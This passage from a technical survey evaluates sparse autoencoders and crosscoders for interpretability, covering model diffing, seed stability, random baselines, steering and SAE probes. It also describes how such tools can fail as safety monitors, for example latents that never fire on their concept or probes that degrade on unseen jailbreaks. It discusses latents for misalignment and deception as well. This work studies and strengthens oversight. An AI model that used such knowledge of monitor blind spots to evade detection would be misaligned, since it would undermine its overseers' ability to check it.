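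Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the two models. Using all latents cut the divergence by 78% over the nine tokens and by 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct cut the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did. An auditor who inspected every latent could therefore still miss much of what changed.

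### What survived, and what "new" means

The 134 BatchTopK latents are much easier to interpret than the typical chat-only latent of the L1 crosscoder. Several concern refusal. One of these activates on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a hostile remark about French people, which activates a latent for stereotypes instead. Another activates after the model has refused. Two activate on false statements by the user, and others activate on personal questions about the model or requests for information it can't access.

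Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal latents by adding their directions to the activations for "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful requests, the model replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home". With the stereotype latent, its reply warned about harmful generalisations before discussing cheese. Both replies eventually gave some information about cheesemaking. These latents therefore affect the chat model's replies as their descriptions suggest.

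Fine-tuning did not necessarily create these concepts. In the decoupling example, even the informative dictionary has a chat-only latent, for the 20 inputs on which only the chat model uses the concept. Its ratios are 0, yet the base model has the same concept in the same direction and uses it on other inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that the model now uses in new situations. Of their 109 pairs, about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, so this may be common. A new use of an old concept could matter as much to an auditor as a new concept, but it would need a different explanation.

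The evidence also comes from small models and a single middle layer, and little of it concerns base-only or shared latents. A shared latent can also hide a change. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors had little or even negative correlation, which might mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept differently.

### Later criticism and alternatives

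BatchTopK removes the penalty on norms but still favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces each model's error by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, so it beats an exclusive latent that reduces one model's error by 1.0. They tried selecting latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the scaling test did not increase.

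In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), the same team questioned whether crosscoders should be the default. They trained an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations, an approach that Aranguri, Drori and Nanda developed at the same time in *SAE on activation differences* (2025). The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Such an SAE also does not label concepts as new. It represents a concept with strength 1 in one model and 0.25 in the other as a difference of 0.75.

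In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term that requires the crosscoder's non-shared latents to reconstruct the difference between the models. They tested the method on ten models that had each learned a known narrow behaviour, such as a false belief or a habit of giving risky financial advice. In each of the ten, the method found a latent that affected the behaviour, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in at most five. As a control, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal norms in the two models, so the method produced no false difference. The control doesn't cover the harder case of a concept that both models have at different strengths.

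Kassem and colleagues' results also suggest that some of these behaviours were not entirely new. When they added the direction of a misalignment latent to the *base* model's activations, that model gave misaligned answers too. They conclude that the capability was already there but normally inactive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead fixed the groups in advance. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some latents for model A and some for model B, and leaves the rest shared. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector for B. In a simulation with 2,048 planted concepts, of which about 50 were exclusive to each model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed among the exclusive latents. Two latents, one from each reserved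 set, can together represent a shared concept, as in Latent Decoupling.

For reserved latents, a zero norm is not evidence of exclusivity, because the researchers imposed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without relying on the crosscoder's own decoders. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and had an AI judge compare the effects of the original and translated directions on the two models' replies. Latents from the reserved sets received the top score for exclusivity more often than a standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents. One reserved latent controlled Qwen's agreement with Chinese government narratives, and another controlled claims of American superiority in Llama. Low similarity can also mean that the linear map translated the direction poorly,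 so it is weaker evidence that a feature is exclusive than high similarity is that a feature is shared.

Counts of features unique to one model need the same caution. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, learned significantly fewer unique features than a dense one. But on Gemma, changing only the sparsity rule reduced the number of apparently unique features from 3,176 to 134.

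### Block crosscoders and the opposite error

Crosscoders can also use blocks instead of single latents, so that a ring of related concepts has one code in both models. Jerpelea and Ananthram built such a crosscoder and found that it often put a feature exclusive to model A and one exclusive to model B in the same block. The block then has nonzero decoders for both models, so the two exclusive features look like one shared feature.

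This mistake is unlikely with an ordinary latent. Its code is a single number, so the two features would always have to occur together and with proportional strengths. A three-dimensional block can represent both features independently. If A has a feature that lies on a line and B has one that lies on a ring, A's decoder can use the first coordinate and B's the other two. When both features are present, they still count as only one active block under the block rule.

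To fix this, Jerpelea and Ananthram borrowed the idea of reserved latents. They divided the blocks into shared, A-only and B-only sets, which they call dedicated feature columns. In a simulation with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, such mergers became much rarer but did not disappear.

Jerpelea and Ananthram then applied the repaired crosscoder to the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. To check the result, they matched its blocks to those of block models trained on DINOv3 or CLIP alone. The crosscoder recovered 82% of DINOv3's blocks but only 53% of CLIP's. Of the recovered DINOv3 blocks, 73% matched blocks reserved for DINOv3, while 62% of the recovered CLIP blocks matched shared ones. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINOv3's or are harder to recover.

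The 73% may also reflect the reserved space. When the same researchers compared separately trained block models of DINOv3 and CLIP, they found few blocks that were truly private to one model. Applying Latent Scaling to the reserved blocks, with a matrix in place of the single factor $\beta$, could show how much of their content the other model also contains.

Decoder norms can also be misleading within a single model. *fmxcoders* (2026) examines crosscoders that span several layers of one network. Their norms are spread evenly across the layers, as if each feature persisted through the network, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive each latent's activation.

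## Tests on real networks without known features: repeated runs and random baselines

When a real network's true features are unknown, researchers can retrain an SAE from a different random start and check whether the same latents return. They can also apply the method where there is little to find, such as in an untrained network, and check whether the scores drop. Either test can expose a false feature, but a latent that passes both may still be wrong.

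### Matching latents across runs

Latents come in an arbitrary order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans.

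A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since even the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would usually have a similarity below 0.2 with a given latent's decoder direction. But 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a "labrador" latent that has absorbed "dog" can still match one that has not.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia, the overlap fell when the SAE was wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

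Many orphans were easy to describe. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying which texts activated it. Yet its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was just 0.10. A clear description is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same latent, and any single run misses many patterns that people could describe.

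The choice of seed can also affect comparisons between layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match latents between adjacent layers, and some of their success may have come from the shared seed.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure. For two dictionaries of $m$ latents, with decoder directions $a_i$ and $a'_i$, they average the similarity over the best pairing $\pi$:

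$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1m\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\big(a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This score is an average similarity that ignores the encoder, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the latents were shared. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The dictionary was also half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, and the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

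The two studies also differ on which design is more consistent between runs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1. Song and colleagues' L1 SAE had many rarely active latents, which agree poorly between runs and lower the average, so the ranking depends partly on how much weight rare latents receive.

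### Stable latents and recurring subspaces

It is hard to tell from only two runs whether a latent usually returns or returned by luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. About half of the latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth returned in at most 5%.

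The researchers switched off random sets of stable and unstable latents, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tro". Of their descriptions, 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

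Unstable latents may still matter even if their average effect is small, because a feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations would have little effect on ordinary text. Song and colleagues found that rare features are the hardest to reproduce. On Pythia, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

Some unstable latents may be different ways of dividing the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by planting 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane and eight active on each input. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. A latent for one of the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the plane recurred more reliably than chance. In this case repeated training can identify the plane but not the directions within it, much as regression could identify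 a cluster of near-duplicate variables but not which one mattered.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents of one run spanned roughly the same region as those of another, but by effective rank this region had about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 232 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Sharing a region this large is also weak evidence of which latents belong together. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't show that every unstable latent arises in this way.

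Stability may be predictable without repeating the training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six statistics from a single run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The crowding of a latent's neighbours alone exceeded 80%. The share of stable latents fell from about 64% with 64 active latents to 56% with 128 and close to zero with 256, so this percentage depends on the SAE at least as much as on the network.

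### Why agreement is not truth

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared different kinds of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
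| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At about 60 active latents, the L1 SAE is far steadier than TopK but reconstructs less well. The second and third rows show that it is also steadier when the two explain nearly the same variance, but it then uses almost three times as many active latents as TopK.

The L1 penalty could produce this agreement without bringing the latents any closer to the true features. When two features always occur together, many pairs of directions fit the data equally well, and the L1 penalty favors the narrowest pair. Every L1 run that reaches the optimum will therefore learn the same pair, and both latents will be wrong. TopK doesn't favor any of these pairs, so its runs may end with different ones.

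Absorption can recur in the same way, because a new seed doesn't change which dictionary the objective favors. Repeated runs can therefore reveal only errors caused by the random start. Changing the width, sparsity or type of penalty is a stronger test, though absorption may persist after a switch between TopK and L1 because both can favor it.

Song and colleagues nonetheless make a good case for reporting agreement between runs as standard practice. If latents can be matched between runs, researchers can reuse their descriptions instead of starting again with each SAE. Agreement also matters when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check the latents against those data. Song and colleagues answer the objection that SAEs need only provide a useful description by arguing that a description is more useful when its parts are stable. They accept a single run for exploration,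 but want researchers to support claims about causes or safety with measured stability.

They also used planted features to test whether agreement between runs tracks recovery of the true features. When the SAE had as many latents as there were features, both the agreement between runs and the match with the true features were close to 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match was still 0.95, but agreement was only 0.77. The extra latents had no feature of their own and turned out differently in each run, so low agreement can understate recovery.

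Song and colleagues conclude from these experiments that agreement is a practical lower bound on recovery. But the features they planted had no hierarchy, so the simulations left out a main reason why different runs make the same mistake. With hierarchical features such as "dog" and "labrador", agreement could be near 1 even though recovery was poor.

Training methods can increase agreement directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The proportion of live latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at 40 active latents per input, the penalty reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

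Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unregularised SAE of that size for comparison. With the penalty, the automatic procedure found a valid description for only 185 of 300 sampled surviving latents, compared with all 300 without it. For latents with a valid description, the average interpretability score hardly changed.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. But the training made some latents less reproducible than they were in the pool, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

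### SAEs trained on random networks

In a well-known demonstration from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for interpretability research. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to $B$ randomised versions of it, then compare the scores:

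$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A small p-value means that a random network would be unlikely to match the real network's score. A score averaged over thousands of latents doesn't show which of them are true features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the trained models, copies with random weights of the same mean and variance, and the models as they were before training. They trained TopK SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE. To score each description, they gave a language model texts with some words marked and had it judge from the description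 whether the marks showed where the latent was active.

In small models, the trained network scored higher than the random one, but for the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction scores for the two were also often similar. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual input vector, and the description scores fell almost to chance.

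The noise control suggests that a random network does so well because it still gives the word "lion" the same input vector every time it occurs, and later layers transform that vector without erasing it. If the input is a sparse sum $x=Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same sparse code $z$ with a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a random nonlinear layer can even make its input easier to encode sparsely.

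An SAE latent for "lion" in a random network accurately describes the activations, because the network carries that information even though it has not learned to use it for predicting text. A high description score therefore confirms a pattern in the activations, but that pattern may come from the text alone. A forum reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* similarly says it is unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. It also reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers consider the result valid but partly due to the automatic scoring procedure.

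Other measurements do separate trained networks from random ones. In the trained Pythia models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained network than from a random one. Seed stability also separated the two. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had high description scores.

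### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network but prevents part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used this control on language models after a simulation with known true features.

The simulation used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with about 20 active per input, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8, while TopK found 99.9% of the features.

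When feature frequencies varied widely, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. About a third of the planted features were active on fewer than one input in 10,000, so the SAEs had few examples of them.

This simulation is very crowded, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active at once. The rule of thumb for stable codes would require about 200 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulation had only 50 features, also in 100 dimensions, and BatchTopK recovered all of them. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the more crowded problem was still solvable, at least when all features were equally frequent. The other designs explained much of the variance but learned the wrong directions.

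TopK also matched the true directions best when Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka came last. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best at detecting features on the same benchmark. The ranking therefore depends on the training setup or on the measure, and TopK's advantage may not be general.

For the tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions, so the SAE can learn only when to use them. A *frozen encoder* produces activation patterns that are random apart from a learned threshold, while the decoder learns. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

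The best restricted versions came close to the fully trained SAEs on three common measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with a single latent per concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In causal editing, researchers transfer latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

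These comparisons take the best baseline for each measure. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B look different:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The researchers made 30 comparisons between trained and restricted SAEs, covering two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

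A causal editing score of 0.55 is also only slightly better than the score for an edit that does nothing, which would get about 0.5 because the metric averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version. The small gaps on that model are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the latents.

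The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are not simply random. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the constraint leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful for editing.

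Their variations on the experiment support this explanation. When they required each latent's direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it could still have a similarity of about 0.31 to a chosen perpendicular direction, and editing scored 0.68. With fully frozen directions, editing scored at most 0.56. A small learned component was enough to produce most of the benefit. The experiment shows that editing scores barely distinguish accurate directions from rough ones, which is a serious weakness if researchers use those scores to identify true features.

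The interpretability result has a different cause. Automated descriptions and sparse probing use the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The scoring also compared texts that activated a latent with random texts that did not, so an overly broad description could still score well.

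Another problem with sparse probing is that it picks the best latent from tens of thousands, some of which will correlate with a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues think this is why even random activation patterns scored well above 0.5. They present their findings as a criticism of current measures, not as a verdict against SAEs. They advise researchers to train all three baselines alongside any new design and compare them with it on each measure separately.

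### Measures that detect an untrained SAE

Measures can also fail a simpler test, in which both parts of the SAE are random. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. It used the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 and two sets of photographs that people had labelled, one for details of birds and the other for everyday objects.

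Three existing measures did poorly on CLIP. The first, based on whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other, gave an untrained SAE almost the same score as trained ones. The second, based on training a predictor to link latents to labels, failed on the birds but not on the everyday objects. The third, which measures whether similar images stay close together, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

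Klotz and colleagues proposed two measures that did separate them. The *matching score* compares the images on which a latent is active with those that have a given label. If one latent is not enough, the method can add one or two more to cover what is missing, so it can still match a concept that has been split across latents. Larger dictionaries get better matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width.

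The second measure tests the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in one detail. For example, an image generator changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. The latents matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score on this measure fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations.

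The two measures can disagree. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply. A latent can match "spotted" by tracking some other trait that spotted birds in the photographs tend to share, in which case it won't respond when only the spots change. The same problem arose with $X_3$ in the regression example, which predicted $y$ well without affecting it.

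These results don't show whether the new measures would also pass Korznikov and colleagues' harder test, in which half of the SAE is trained. The measures also need labels, so they can't assess a latent for a concept nobody has labeled. Because Klotz and colleagues edited the images rather than the activations inside the vision model, even a perfect score would show only that a latent changes with a visible detail, not that the model uses it.

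## Interventions and safety tasks

Researchers use two standard edits to test whether a language model uses a latent. Ablation switches the latent off, and steering adds its direction to the model's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a latent is necessary for a behaviour on a given set of inputs, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. Both tests can mislead when the latent is not a true feature of the network.

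### Switching a latent off or turning it up

For latent $j$, with activation $a_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, the two edits are

$$\text{ablation: } x\to x-a_jd_j,\qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x\to x+\alpha d_j$$

where the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ablated latents whose decoder directions pointed toward a coherent group of output tokens, such as variants of "trust". They also ablated latents of matched size that were active at the same position but had no such group. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating the latent with a coherent group changed the score of its main token more. These latents therefore affect the words they point to, at least on the texts that activate them most. The test covers only the next token, so it gives little evidence about longer behaviours such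 as lying.

Ablation can miss a feature that the SAE has split, because the remaining latents still carry it. *"Many Are My Names"* (2026) recommends steering because adding a signal works even when several latents share the feature. But steering can give false positives, because it can produce a behaviour that the latent doesn't normally contribute to and can succeed with a latent that mixes two features.

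Suppose a model represents deception and role-play by perpendicular unit directions, and a latent labelled "deception" points along $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Steering with a strength of 10 adds 8 units of deception and 6 of role-play. The model starts to lie, and a judge who checks only for lies confirms the label. A latent for deception alone would also make the model lie, at a strength of 8. To tell the two latents apart, the judge would also have to check for role-play, or test whether the latent is active on harmless fiction.

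Changing even a clean latent can disturb others. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a bound on this spillover that grows with the squared overlaps between directions. In a dictionary of 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical overlap is only 0.036, but if later layers read every direction linearly, the unintended changes have a combined length 5.7 times that of the intended one. Layers that ignore small values would be less affected. Miller et al. reduced the overlaps by penalising them, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around the resulting SAE. Replacing a latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" changed Mike to Aquaman in an arithmetic problem and left the answer correct. Because fine-tuning changed the model, the experiment doesn't show that the original Gemma keeps these concepts separate.

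### Control without use

Steering often pushes a latent far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined how much one published result depends on this. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had found two latents in Gemma 2 2B, one more active on names familiar to the model and the other on unfamiliar names. Steering with the unfamiliar-name latent made the model decline to answer.

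Che and Li reproduced the effect. With a steering vector about twice as long as the activation, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. They then edited the latent at only the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the share of questions declined by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it to the value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points. As a control, they moved a direction for refusing harmful requests within its natural range. This raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect at natural values.

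They also exchanged values between matched inputs. *Installing* copies a value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and *removing* does the reverse. *Restoring* puts the original value back after an edit in an earlier layer has changed the behaviour. For installing and removing, the table gives the share of the natural difference in behaviour that the exchange accounts for; for restoring, it gives the share of the earlier edit's effect that restoring reverses.

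| What the researchers edited | Installing | Removing | Restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 latents for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% | Not tested |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% | Not tested |

None of the four effects for the two single latents differs clearly from zero. The agreement latents passed all three tests on nouns that were not used to select them, which is the best evidence here that a model uses what SAE latents represent. But this evidence applies to the set as a whole, because the 147 latents could together carry grammatical number even if many of them split or mix features.

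The second and third rows come from differences between average activations, without an SAE. Llama's direction is nearly sufficient to produce the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. A model may therefore use a feature even when ablating it changes little.

### A correct direction with a silent latent

Monitoring, unlike steering, requires a latent to activate when its feature is present. A latent with the correct direction can still fail to do so, through absorption or for other reasons. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a tiny artificial network that represented 22 features well in eight dimensions. For each feature, he took the latent with the closest direction, presented the feature alone and checked whether the latent activated.

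In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.9, but two of those latents never activated on their feature, even though both had a similarity above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 such latents never activated on their feature. The paper's abstract emphasises a rate of 77% from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 closest latents never activated. Only one of those 17 had reached the 0.9 threshold, so the 77% mostly counts features that the SAE had not recovered.

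The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had a latent for only one side of each pair. Bal's similarity measure ignores sign, so it matched the same latent to the other side too. A measure that required the right sign would not have matched them. But the latent could still steer the missing feature. When Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, which it never takes by itself, the output for the opposite feature rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

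This is a toy setting with one training run per SAE, so its percentages don't carry over to language models. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven had a latent above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those latents was never active on its concept. Seven latents are too few to estimate a rate, but even one such case makes it worth running a latent on examples known to contain the concept before using it as a monitor, since this takes very little compute.

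### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They ranked the SAEs by interpretability, measured by how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity, and separately by how well the latents steered the models. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

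They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. For Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. More interpretable SAEs gained no more from the selection than others, with a correlation of −0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not track usefulness for the best steering latents. This conclusion goes a little beyond the result, because they measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's starting score. An SAE that starts low can easily gain more in percentage terms, which would hide a link between interpretability and the final score. The weak link before selection is still unsurprising, because descriptions are about a latent's inputs, while steering depends on its effect on the output.

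The steering scale comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who compared SAEs with simpler methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of the two layers they tested per model. The simplest rival is the difference of means. Given activations $h$ from texts with and without a concept, it uses the direction

$$w=\operatorname{mean}(h\text{ with the concept})-\operatorname{mean}(h\text{ without it})$$

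A linear probe instead learns the direction that best separates the two sets. Either direction can be used to detect the concept, by taking its inner product with a new activation, or to steer the model toward it. To evaluate steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their harmonic mean. None of these scores measures whether a reply also contains an unwanted second concept, so the mixed deception latent could score well.

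Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the difference of means at both steering and detection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that poor labels and poor selection explained much of the gap. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. The result shows that public SAEs contain good steering directions. It is weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good direction for a particular concept someone needs, because the procedure selects concepts that the SAE represents well.

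### Detecting concepts that already have labels

Safety monitors need reliable detection more than fluent steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved performance on 113 classification tasks. They chose the best method for each task on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the results on test data. With plenty of training data, SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. SAEs didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either, and with wrong labels they did worse than logistic regression.

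SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of data sets. The win rate rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation over the whole text while the baselines used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens. Anthropic had reported an advantage for SAEs in 2024, but that result was based on one data set and a weaker way of combining tokens for the baseline.

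In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on different data sets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A linear probe reached 0.999. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

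The SAE itself had lost some of the information. A probe on its reconstructions did worse than a probe on the original activations by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data. This is worrying for a monitor, because the loss would barely have shown up in tests on familiar data.

SAEs helped the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The linear probe benefited from the corrected data, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find similar flaws in data, but then showed that an ordinary probe could reveal them too.

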